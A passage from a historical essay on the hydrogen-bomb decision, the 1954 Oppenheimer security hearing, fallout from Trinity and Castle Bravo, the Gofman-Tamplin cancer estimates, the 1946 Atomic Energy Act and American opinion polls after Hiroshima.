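A bomb a hundred times as powerful as existing ones would therefore devastate about 20 times the area, and one a thousand times as powerful about 100 times the area. The committee used the same ranges. Few military targets are that large, so the committee concluded that the weapon would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

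The members disagreed about how absolute their refusal should be, and they attached two statements. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority annex. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", and that the United States could set an example by limiting the scale of war. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

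Fermi and Rabi, in the minority annex, used harsher language but made a more conditional proposal. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say so publicly and invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. American aircraft had just detected the first Soviet test from its radioactive debris. But a country could do years of secret work before it had anything to test.

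Strauss answered in a letter to Truman on 25 November, arguing that the United States had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy and that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since 1942 and, like Lawrence, feared that the Russians were already working on one. For them, the important comparison was between a world in which both countries had hydrogen bombs and one in which only Stalin did. The majority's reply was that atomic bombs would deter Stalin just as well. This was plausible as a military judgement, but it did not address how frightened the public and America's allies might be.

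The commissioners split three to two against the crash programme. Truman then consulted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the AEC chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the programme. On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for about seven minutes, by Lilienthal's account. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. He announced the decision the same day.

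These advisers had most of what the Chicago scientists lacked in 1945. The government asked for their opinion before it decided, they had seen the technical facts, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. Truman still overruled them, based on a forecast about Soviet behaviour.

The forecast was largely right. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, nevertheless argued that the United States could safely have waited because its atomic stockpile was so far ahead. The advisers' technical judgement was also mostly sound. The design that Teller favoured in 1949 proved unworkable, but he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952, three years after the report.

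### The hearing of 1954

By 1953 Strauss was chairman of the AEC. That December its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who as Groves's deputy had handled Szilard's petition, sent Oppenheimer a letter suspending his security clearance and listing the charges. Nearly all of them concerned Communist friends, relatives and donations, most of which the government had known about for years. The last charge alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it. It also alleged that he had overstepped his role as an adviser by having the committee's two annexes shown to senior staff at Los Alamos.

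A three-member board under Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the Army, heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Bush told the board that the charges were badly drafted, because they could be read as putting a man on trial for holding strong opinions. Rabi said that if the AEC did not want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop asking for it. Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal. But he said he had often found Oppenheimer's actions confusing and would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When asked directly about the clearance, he said that, judging by Oppenheimer's actions since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it.

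The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, with the chemist Ward Evans dissenting. All three members thought Oppenheimer loyal. The majority did not find that he had actively discouraged scientists after January 1950, but they found his conduct on the hydrogen bomb "disturbing", partly because the work would have started sooner with his enthusiastic support. An adviser could meet that standard only by agreeing with the policy.

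The commissioners upheld the decision against Oppenheimer on 29 June by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract expired. They dropped the hydrogen bomb as a reason and relied on his associations and on "defects" of character. The criticism of his character had some basis, since he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. Henry Smyth, who dissented, had written the Army's 1945 public history of the atomic bomb project and had voted against the crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

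In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the AEC's responsibilities, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and run an unfair process. She did not rehear the evidence or decide whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

### Whether the case silenced later advisers

Many scientists predicted that the Oppenheimer case would lead scientists to withhold advice. Hundreds of staff at Los Alamos signed protests, and some of Teller's old friends refused to shake his hand. These reactions show how angry people were, but not that anyone withheld advice.

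Some prominent advisers did not. Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee, wrote to the commissioners about the case on 14 June 1954, two weeks before they voted. He then read the letter to the committee and asked whether the members wanted it in their record. In 1958 Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer, led a White House study on how to detect nuclear tests, and he argued against Teller and Strauss in favour of a test ban. A decade later he publicly opposed an American missile defence system.

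But Rabi and Bethe were famous professors who could have returned to their universities without a clearance, while a weapons designer at Livermore would have lost his job. Anyone who learned from the case to keep quiet would also have left nothing in the minutes, so the lack of examples is not strong evidence that nobody did. The hearing ended Oppenheimer's work as a government adviser. It plausibly discouraged other people from speaking up, especially junior staff, but nobody has measured that effect.

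The AEC may have done more to discourage candour by publishing the transcript. Gray had told witnesses that the proceedings were confidential, but in June 1954 the AEC released nearly a thousand pages of them, including Teller's answers. The transcript gave historians a far fuller source than Arneson's notes, and it is the source of Oppenheimer's remark about not knowing beans. He made that remark nine years after the meeting, under oath, while trying to keep his clearance.

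## Radiation and fallout: what health staff recorded and what the public was told

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, told the British government in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 was feasible. They also warned that its radioactivity would kill people miles from the explosion. They calculated that a day after the explosion, the debris would still give off as much radiation as a hundred tons of radium. The wind would carry most of the debris away in a cloud that killed everybody along a strip several miles long, and rain would make the danger worse by washing it onto the ground. People exposed to the radiation would feel no effects until hours later. Frisch and Peierls concluded that Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable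 as a weapon for use by this country". They still wanted Britain to start making one, to deter Germany.

Frisch and Peierls got some numbers wrong. They put the amount of uranium needed for a bomb about thirty times too low, and they assumed a lethal dose of 1,000 roentgens, more than twice the dose doctors now expect to kill half of untreated people. (The roentgen measures exposure to X-rays or gamma rays, and one roentgen of gamma rays gives a dose of about one rad, a later unit.) But they said nobody knew the safe limit accurately and biologists urgently needed to find it. The bombs used on Japan exploded too high to drop much radioactive material nearby, and most of the radiation victims received their dose in the first minute. Later tests near the ground produced the fallout that the memorandum described.

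### How radiation dropped out of the discussion

By 1945 biologists had done much of that research, yet Truman, Stimson and Byrnes knew almost nothing about radiation when they decided how to use the bomb. In *A Very Pleasant Way to Die*, Malloy used the project's medical and military files to work out why.

Interest in radiation was high at first. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Arthur Compton thought the best military use of fission would be to scatter radioactive material over the enemy. When Compton took charge of the Met Lab, he appointed a radiologist, Robert Stone, to run a Health Division that would protect people working near the reactors. By 1944 project staff knew that radiation sickness and changes in the blood appeared at somewhere between 20 and 100 roentgens. They had also seen fatal bleeding in animals, and tumours after nonlethal doses. They had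 documented most of the serious injuries that Japanese doctors would see in August 1945.

Few of these findings reached Los Alamos, because compartmentalization kept the health staff and the bomb's designers apart. The designers were also used to thinking about blast. In December 1941 Kistiakowsky left radioactivity out of a study of the bomb's effects because it had "no counterpart in ordinary bombs". The Air Forces had standard codes for blast damage that any planner understood, but nobody had equivalent codes for radiation exposure. Many physicists also believed that the body could fully repair radiation damage.

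Some of the people in charge had considered using radioactive poisons as weapons and disliked the idea. Conant led a study of them in 1943, and Groves wrote that he did not believe the United States would use them first. The papers repeatedly compared these weapons with poison gas. Malloy found no evidence that anyone told Roosevelt or Stimson about this work.

In May 1945 Oppenheimer told the Target Committee that radiation would be lethal within about six-tenths of a mile and harmful within a mile, but he made recommendations only for the safety of American aircrews and occupying troops. On 31 May he told the Interim Committee that neutrons would be dangerous for at least two-thirds of a mile. The notes of that committee's meetings record no other mention of radiation. The physicist Norman Ramsey later said the planners assumed that anyone with radiation damage "would have been killed with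 a brick first".

According to Physics World, a 1983 book by Peter Pringle and James Spigelman offered a rival explanation, that scientists knew many people would die years later but did not realise politicians would care. This may fit some of the health staff, but they had no part in the discussions about using the bomb. The records support the view that those at the top did not know, though Groves and Conant are harder to judge because in 1943 they had treated radioactive poisons as similar to poison gas. Malloy found no sign of a coordinated plan to keep the facts from Stimson, and he doubts that Truman would have given up the bomb if he had known them. But he thinks a briefing might have changed the discussion of targets and warnings, which is plausible given how uneasy Stimson and Marshall already were.

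### Fallout at Trinity

A month before the test, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee of Los Alamos warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. *Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud*, dated 16 June 1945, drew on a rehearsal in May, when the laboratory blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive mixed with some radioactive material. Hirschfelder and Magee knew how much of the radioactivity had stuck to grains of each size, and could calculate how fast each size would fall.

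Grains about a tenth of a millimetre across worried them most. These would take between 35 minutes and two and a half hours to fall from 12,000 feet, long enough for a 30-mile-an-hour wind to carry them between about 17 and 71 miles. They would hold about 18 per cent of the radioactivity, so each mile of the cloud's path would receive about a third of one per cent. Hirschfelder and Magee guessed that the path would be three miles wide. For someone standing in it T hours after the explosion, they calculated

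dose rate = 7 / T roentgens per hour

Adding up the hourly exposure from the first hour to the twenty-fourth gives 7 × ln 24, or about 22 roentgens. The project's limit for its own workers was 0.1 roentgens a day.

On 6 July, ten days before the test, the same two men circulated a second memorandum, *Improbability of Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud*. They now expected the fireball to vaporise sand, which would condense into a smoke too fine to settle and carry off much of the radioactivity. They cut their estimate by a factor of between 2 and 10, but admitted they could not calculate how much of the radioactivity would stick to the smoke. Hirschfelder later recalled that "very few people believed us" about fallout. That may be true of the June memorandum, but by the time of the second one the two men partly doubted it themselves.

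The medical staff had trouble getting any safety plan approved for the Trinity test. When Captain James Nolan, a doctor at Los Alamos, took one to Groves in June, Groves asked whether he was a "Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner. The National Security Archive (2024) reports that Groves eventually agreed to monitoring and an evacuation plan, largely to avoid legal trouble. Nolan's plan assumed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. By 10 July, Oppenheimer had approved evacuation only if the total reached 60 to 100 roentgens. The Army stationed 144 men nearby with supplies for 450 people, and had a press release ready that blamed gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

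After the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, reported to Groves on 21 July that dust from the cloud had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wrote that no house his staff had checked had received a dangerous amount, but he wanted any repeat held at least 150 miles from where anyone lived. He was blunter the next day in a private letter to Nolan. Monitors had found a canyon where the dose came to 230 roentgens, and Warren wrote that in a steady wind "we would have had a high mortality!!"

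The surveyors had overlooked a ranch near that canyon, where a couple named Ratliff lived with their grandson. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the Los Alamos health group, estimated that the family received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable amount was 1.4. The June formula, extended to two weeks, gives about 41. That is close to Hempelmann's estimate, but partly by luck, because the bomb was about four times as powerful as Hirschfelder and Magee had assumed.

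Hempelmann and his colleagues visited the Ratliffs several times, tested their drinking water and found them in excellent health. Apparently nobody told the Ratliffs that they might be at risk. When a caller told Groves that the medical staff were worried about one family, he answered that there was nothing he could do. Hempelmann later said that a few people had probably received too much radiation, "but they couldn't prove it and we couldn't prove it".

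The project's staff did not know what such doses would do over a lifetime, and some hoped for the best. But they knew the doses and concealed them from the people who had received them. According to the National Security Archive, later research for the National Cancer Institute attributed to the test about 10 per cent of thyroid cancers, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers, among New Mexico's 1945 population.

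### What Groves said, July to November 1945

On 25 July Warren told Groves he thought American troops could attack through an area just hit by an atomic bomb if a strong wind blew the dust away from them, they had armoured vehicles and masks, and monitors drove ahead to find a safe path. Five days later Groves told Marshall that he expected "no damaging effects" on the ground from radioactive materials, and that troops could cross immediately, on foot if desired.

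Burr cites Barton Bernstein, who reads this as evidence of how little people knew about the effects of nuclear weapons. But Groves's own medical chief had just warned him. I find Malloy's explanation more convincing. He argues that Groves paid little attention to anything that did not help finish the bomb and avoided raising awkward subjects with his superiors. Groves had no obvious reason to deceive Marshall about a danger to American soldiers, so he seems to have believed what he wanted to be true.

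After Hiroshima, reports came from Japan of people who had seemed to recover and then lost their hair, bled and died. On 24 August two Health Division scientists at Oak Ridge, Paul Henshaw and Robert Coveyou, wrote that the reports were "in the main, trustworthy". Henshaw and Coveyou had no data from Japan and relied on what the project had learned before the bombing.

The next morning Groves telephoned Lieutenant Colonel Charles Rea, a surgeon who ran the hospital at Oak Ridge and had no expertise in radiation. (Malloy dates the transcript to 25 August and Burr to 28 August.) Groves wanted to hear that the reports were propaganda, and Rea gave him that answer, attributing the deaths to "just good old thermal burns". Groves said he worried the stories would create sympathy for the Japanese. He then read out an Associated Press article which said that American laboratories had known about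 such effects before the war, and told Rea, "This is what hurts us."

Groves was looking for a rebuttal to the reports before he had an answer, and he asked someone who was unlikely to give him anything else. But the transcript doesn't prove that he knew the reports were true. There is no sign that he had seen the memorandum by Henshaw and Coveyou, and he had already ordered a survey team to Japan.

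The survey team removed most of the doubt about the Japanese medical reports. Its leader, General Thomas Farrell, cabled Groves in mid-September that they were "essentially correct". Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki* quotes *The New York Times* of 12 September, in which Groves said that if people had died from radiation, "the number was very small". In November Groves told a Senate committee that, as he understood it from the doctors, radiation was "a very pleasant way to die".

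By then Groves could not claim that he didn't know. He no longer denied the deaths, but he played down their number and described them in a way that nobody who had read the clinical reports could have believed. A doctor may have given him that description, but no surviving record names one. In public, he and Oppenheimer attacked a false newspaper claim that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years, but said little about the radiation from the explosion itself, which had caused most of the radiation sickness. Stone, the head of the Health Division, wrote to a colleague that he could "hardly believe my eyes" when he read a statement by Oppenheimer that seemed to deny any radioactive hazard.

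### The fallout from Castle Bravo

The AEC had the Trinity measurements, and its weapons scientists had considered fallout again before testing bombs at ground level in Nevada. In *JANGLE Fallout Problems* (1951), Gaelen Felt of Los Alamos described a meeting on what would happen "at moderate distances" from those explosions. The group expected at most about 10 roentgens 50 miles from a surface test.

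Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, was also a surface explosion, and its yield was far higher than expected. It lifted huge amounts of pulverised coral, which came down as white powder on inhabited atolls to the east. The fallout reached 82 people from Rongelap (some of whom were on a neighbouring atoll), more than 150 people on Utirik and 28 American servicemen on Rongerik. It also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. Doctors estimated that people on Rongelap itself received about 175 roentgens before the Navy removed them two days later. Many of them vomited, and about two weeks after the explosion their hair fell out and burns appeared on their skin.

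On 11 March the AEC announced that during a "routine atomic test" it had moved 264 people as a precaution after some unexpected exposure to radioactivity. It added, "There were no burns. All were reported well." The statement about burns may have been true that day, because most burns had not yet appeared, but it was wrong within a week. The boat reached port on 14 March with its crew ill. At the end of the month Strauss, the AEC's chairman, said the boat must have been inside the announced danger area, though its navigation records put it outside. He also suggested that chemicals in the coral had caused the men's sores. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

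Japanese scientists worked out much of what had happened from the ash on the boat. Kenjiro Kimura's group at the University of Tokyo found fission products and also uranium-237, which forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium-238. Fusion produces neutrons that fast, so the bomb must have contained a lot of ordinary uranium, which fusion had caused to split. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist who had examined the boat, gave the data to Rotblat, who was by then back in Britain. Rotblat calculated that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, which explained why there was so much fallout. In the United States, the physicist Ralph Lapp published his own estimates of how far fallout could spread.

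In an official account released on 15 February 1955, almost a year after the test, the AEC said that fallout had covered about 7,000 square miles so heavily that anyone there might have needed to leave or take shelter to survive.

The records indicate that the designers did not know how powerful the bomb would be. The test organisers knew before firing it that the winds had become less favourable, and they had not evacuated Rongelap, as the Navy had for much smaller tests in 1946, so they were hoping that things would go well. The long delay in disclosure afterwards was concealment. Some of it protected a real secret, because the contents of the ash could reveal how the bomb was built. But that secret did not justify saying that the islanders were in good health or keeping the public from learning how far fallout could travel.

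### Gofman and Tamplin's 16,000 cancers

By 1969 the argument had moved to much smaller doses. Federal guidelines allowed the average American to receive 0.17 rad a year from nuclear plants and other man-made sources, not counting medical X-rays. John Gofman, a physician and chemist, had set up the biomedical programme at the AEC's Livermore laboratory. He and his colleague Arthur Tamplin asked what would happen if the whole population received that much.

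Gofman and Tamplin had come to the question partly by defending the AEC's position. Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in Pittsburgh, had claimed that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 400,000 American infants and unborn children. Tamplin thought the true figure was at most about 4,000. By Gofman and Tamplin's account, AEC officials wanted Tamplin to publish his criticism of Sternglass without his own estimate, and he refused.

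In October 1969 they presented their calculation at an engineers' conference in San Francisco. They drew on studies of Japanese survivors and of patients who had received X-rays, and concluded that each rad raised the rate of every kind of cancer by about 1 per cent. In round numbers:

0.17 rad a year × 30 years ≈ 5 rads

5 rads × 1 per cent per rad = 5 per cent more cancer

5 per cent of about 320,000 cancer deaths a year = 16,000

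They soon doubled their estimate of the risk per rad, which gave 32,000, and called for cutting the permitted dose at least tenfold. The result depended on assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose, however small the dose, and that radiation raises the natural rate of every type of cancer by the same percentage. The evidence for both assumptions came from doses far above 0.17 rad a year, usually received all at once.

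The AEC attacked both assumptions, and pointed to experiments in which animals suffered less harm when they received a dose slowly. Its main reply was that nuclear power gave the public a tiny fraction of the permitted dose, so the 16,000 deaths were imaginary. The AEC was right about actual exposures, and people who quoted the figure as a death toll from nuclear power were misusing it. But Gofman and Tamplin had an obvious answer, which was that the industry could accept a lower limit if it didn't need the existing one.

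Livermore took away most of Tamplin's research staff, and Gofman lost the AEC's support for his work on chromosomes and cancer. Gofman left the laboratory in 1973, and Tamplin left two years later. Both men said the AEC was punishing them, but the AEC and the laboratory denied it. The timing supports Gofman and Tamplin's claim, but laboratories also cut programmes for other reasons, so the cuts alone do not prove the motive.

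In November 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee published its own estimate for the same dose of 0.17 rad a year. It expected about 3,000 to 15,000 additional cancer deaths annually, most likely 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate was slightly above the top of that range, and their second was more than twice the top. The committee thought they had overestimated the risk, but it assumed, as they had, that harm was proportional to dose, and it called the existing limit unnecessarily high.

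The AEC had already started to give way in June 1971, when it proposed that designers of nuclear power plants hold the dose at the plant boundary to about a hundredth of what the rules then allowed for an individual. Other critics, including the state of Minnesota, had been pressing for stricter limits, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Gofman and Tamplin. The AEC's error was to defend the high limit on the grounds that actual exposures were low. It had not hidden the evidence in this case, and nobody yet knew the true risk of small doses.

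## Press, opinion surveys and Congress after Hiroshima

After the White House announced the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, project scientists could say what they had been working on. Within weeks, some were telling the public, as they had told Stimson without success, that the American monopoly would be short and that safety depended on international control. Pollsters were asking about the same issues, so their surveys show which parts of the message people accepted.

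### From the laboratories to the newspapers

At first the War Department asked the scientists for "the greatest possible reserve", as Szilard put it in December 1945. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the scientists' movement, which traces the request to Groves and reports that the scientists' groups stayed publicly quiet for two months. A few individuals did speak out. *Scientists Horrified*, a press report from early September, says that Samuel Allison, one of the directors of the Trinity test, spoke for seventeen scientists horrified by the use of the bomb. Allison had hoped that dropping one on an unoccupied island would be enough.

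Meanwhile, staff at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were forming associations. *400 Experts Decry Lone Atom Policy; See 'Unending' War* (1945), a front-page New York Times story on 14 October, reported that 400 Los Alamos scientists thought efforts to keep the bomb secret would be disastrous. In November, 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for international control, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945).

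By 31 October people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It began with a small office and one secretary and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its own *Our History*. Most active members were young. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945, only six were thirty-five or older. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi, Compton and Conant, who already advised the government, did not take part.

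In December Rabinowitch and other Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where they could publish opinions they had been unable to voice during the war. The following year the movement brought out *One World or None*, a one-dollar book by scientists, generals and commentators, five of them Nobel laureates. Time's *World War III Preview* called it a "calm, hair-raising warning".

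The authors were still under Army security rules. They could use anything in Smyth's official history, and Time's *Heads Up* quotes the Chicago association's argument that this book had already made the most essential secrets public. They could explain fission and describe what a bomb did to a city, but they could not explain in detail how the weapon worked. At first they could not show that they had objected before the bombing, because the Franck Report and Szilard's petition were still secret.

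### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

The movement's first political fight was over a bill that lawyers for the War Department had drafted with the Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy who could be military officers. The commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, patents and technical information. It would also have had full power over any research, however small, involving fission or the change of one element into another.

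May held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and Groves, Bush and Conant were among those who testified in favour. Szilard took copies of the bill to the Met Lab at about the same time, and the Chicago association met that evening. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken and that he believed they had been "duped". He may have been right about Oppenheimer, who told a congressional committee the following week that he did not know much about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything under that bill".

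Scientists at Los Alamos were slower to oppose the bill than those at Chicago and Oak Ridge. According to Drueding, this was because Oppenheimer had let them talk freely with each other during the war, and they were more willing to believe him when he said he was working to improve the bill. But the 400 who protested against secrecy in October also worked at Los Alamos, so the disagreement was more about tactics and trust than about the danger.

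Compton objected to the bill's security rules, but he had not signed the telegram and he disliked the campaign. He complained to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by going to congressmen. He thought that scientists who commented on political matters should make clear that they were speaking as citizens. Doing so would have helped listeners distinguish the scientists' knowledge from their opinions, but Compton had not done it himself when he signed the Scientific Panel's advice on using the bomb.

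The scientists soon had help analysing the bill from Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, and support from the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. May was still refusing to reopen the hearings on 14 October, but he held a second day on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. Truman later withdrew his support for the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes this to the testimony, the public outcry and a critical analysis by Truman's assistant John Snyder.

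Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. The physicist Edward Condon advised the committee, and its members spent weeks learning the basics of nuclear physics. Groves opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 June 1946, the House followed on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

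The scientists who had failed to change the plans for the bomb in June 1945 helped to defeat a War Department bill within months. They were better organised by then, but they were also in a much stronger position, because the bill was public and needed votes in Congress. In June they had been asking a few officials to drop a secret plan that no legislature would see.

### What the 1946 Act changed and what it kept

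The scientists got most of what they wanted on control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time members, and made it the owner of all fissionable material. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could take its objections as far as the president, and a military officer had to head the commission's division for military applications. The Act also met one of the scientists' main complaints about the May-Johnson bill, that it made no allowance for international control, by letting any later international agreement override any conflicting parts of the Act.

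The commission also kept almost all the bombs in its own custody under Truman, but the military held nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward. The military still needed presidential authority to use them.

The scientists did much worse on secrecy. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except whatever the commission decided to release. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under this definition a physicist's new idea about bombs was restricted from the start. The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

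The penalties in the 1946 Act were narrower than those in the May-Johnson bill, but the maximum was harsher. According to Drueding, the earlier bill allowed ten years in prison for breaking any security regulation and thirty for doing so with intent to endanger American interests. (The National WWII Museum gives a maximum of five years for sharing atomic information.) Under the Act, a person who passed on restricted data was guilty only if they intended it to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. If the person meant to injure the country, a jury could recommend death. Congress made no exception for a worker who disclosed restricted data to warn people of a hazard.

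McMahon's original bill was much closer to what the scientists wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes the Act's heavy punishments to last-minute changes. Drueding connects the changes to growing tension with the Soviet Union, and reports that opponents portrayed scientists who objected as potential spies. The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was to see restricted data. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement found it increasingly hard to get clearances, and Condon spent years under suspicion from a congressional committee that never proved anything against him.

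Many scientists had expected more openness under civilian control, but civilian control did not guarantee it. The civilian commission, not the Army, issued the misleading statements about Castle Bravo.

### What the polls found

Between 10 and 15 August 1945, interviewers for the pollster George Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of using the new bomb on Japanese cities. According to Gallup (2005), 85 per cent approved and 10 per cent disapproved.

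A poll for *Fortune* magazine that autumn offered more choices. Jackson (1946), in *The Quarter's Polls*, a compilation of national surveys, gives the results:

- 4.5 per cent thought the United States should not have used any atomic bombs.
- 13.8 per cent would have dropped one on an unpopulated region first.
- 53.5 per cent would have used two on cities, "just as we did".
- 22.7 per cent would have quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender.

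In the Met Lab's own poll that July, 72 per cent had wanted some kind of demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the bomb. The public's answers were very different, but they came after the bomb had worked and the war had ended. About half of the respondents in the *Fortune* poll also believed that Japan would have held out for at least six more months without the bomb. The comparison cannot show what Americans would have chosen if asked beforehand.

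The answers about the future were less consistent. The table lists some of the other questions in Jackson's compilation by release date. NORC is the National Opinion Research Center.

| Released in 1945 | Pollster | Question, in brief | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Oct | Gallup | Most important problem in the next year? | Jobs 42%; controlling the bomb 2% |
| 27 Oct | Gallup | Who should control the secret of the bomb? | United States 71%; United Nations 17% |
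| 27 Oct | Gallup | Can the United States keep the secret? | Others will develop bombs 65%; yes 22% |
| 24 Nov | NORC | What should the country rely on more for defence? | A world organisation preventing use 48%; making better bombs 43% |
| 30 Nov | *Fortune* | How soon will another country have a bomb, without our help? | About five years or less 66%; longer 12%; never 5% |
| 1 Dec | NORC | If a world organisation tries to prevent use, which method would work best? | A law against making bombs, with detectives to enforce it 54%; a world police force with its own bombs 31% |
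| 8 Dec | NORC | How much danger of atomic attack on the United States within 25 years? | Real 59%; slight 24%; none 10% |

Most people had accepted the scientists' claim that the American monopoly on the bomb would be short, and two thirds predicted when the Soviet Union would have one far more accurately than Groves had. Most also thought an attack on the United States was a real danger. But hardly anyone named the bomb as the country's most important problem for the coming year.

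Support for international control ranged from 17 to 54 per cent depending on the question. The higher figure overstates support, because NORC asked which method would work best, not whether people wanted one. Gallup probably understated support by asking about a "secret" that the United States could keep or give up. The fairest single figure may be the 48 per cent from an NORC question that asked people to choose between a world organisation and better bombs, though that question did not ask them to give up American bombs first.

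### The Cornell study and the Bikini tests

The Social Science Research Council planned the fullest study, which Cornell University ran in 1946 with money from two foundations. Researchers surveyed the public in June and again in August, before and after the Navy's two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July. The full report, *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947), combined ordinary polling with longer, "intensive" interviews. Eberhart (1947), one of its authors, summarised mainly the interviews for the *Bulletin*.

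By August, 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb. Many were surprised that it had not destroyed more ships at Bikini, but they still regarded it as unlike any other weapon. Yet half said they were not worried about it at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Of those who were not worried, only about one in seven said this was because there was no real threat. Most of the rest conceded the danger but said that worrying was useless, that they were too busy, or that the problem was somebody else's ("I let the government worry about it").

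The scientists had been less successful in persuading people that there was no defence against the bomb. A quarter agreed, but well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries had the bomb. People reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the weapon could also invent protection from it.

A third of the public could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. Those who could overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreigners. Many had just said that other countries would soon have bombs anyway. Eberhart concluded that people could accept a fact without it affecting their other opinions, so simply repeating the warnings might not make them more concerned. This was a serious problem for the movement, which had assumed that anyone who understood the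 monopoly was temporary would want to replace it with an agreement.

### Whether frightening people backfired

Many of the movement's appeals relied on fear. In January 1946 Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, began an article in *Collier's* magazine with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago association advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some scientific background. Activists helped to write many radio programmes, including one in Chicago that described an attack after which troops simply closed off the city. Boyer, a historian of nuclear culture, gives these examples in his essay collection *Fallout* (1998) and argues that the campaign did harm.

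Critics had made similar objections at the time. Bohr wanted the scientists to talk more about what countries could gain by cooperating. The writer Lewis Mumford thought people were starting to ignore the warnings. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, warned in 1947 that fear was "an unreliable ally" that might not produce good results. Boyer thinks events proved them right. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him, and most Americans decided they would be safest if their country had more and bigger weapons than any other.

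The scientists answered that the danger was real and that they always offered a remedy. Urey wrote that he and all the scientists he knew were frightened, so his warning was a sincere judgment as well as a technique. The articles and broadcasts nearly always ended with a call for international control. One veteran of the project argued in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could rally people behind a ban on atomic weapons. But by January 1951 Rabinowitch thought the campaign had failed. He wrote in the *Bulletin* that the public was "half-educated", because it had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out. He concluded that scientists, in trying to frighten people into being rational, had driven many to "abject fear or blind hatred".

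The surveys support only part of this criticism. Boyer argues that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood were rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated. But in September 1945, before the campaign had fully begun, 73 per cent of Americans already wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb. After months of frightening articles, only a quarter told the Cornell interviewers they were worried. The appeals may have failed mostly because they frightened too few people.

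Later polls fit Boyer's account better. According to Time, the share of Americans who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69 per cent in September 1945 to 55 per cent, while the share who wanted to go on making bombs rose from 61 per cent in May 1946 to 70 per cent. But Boyer acknowledges that relations with the Soviet Union worsened over the same period, so the polls cannot show how much of the change his account explains.

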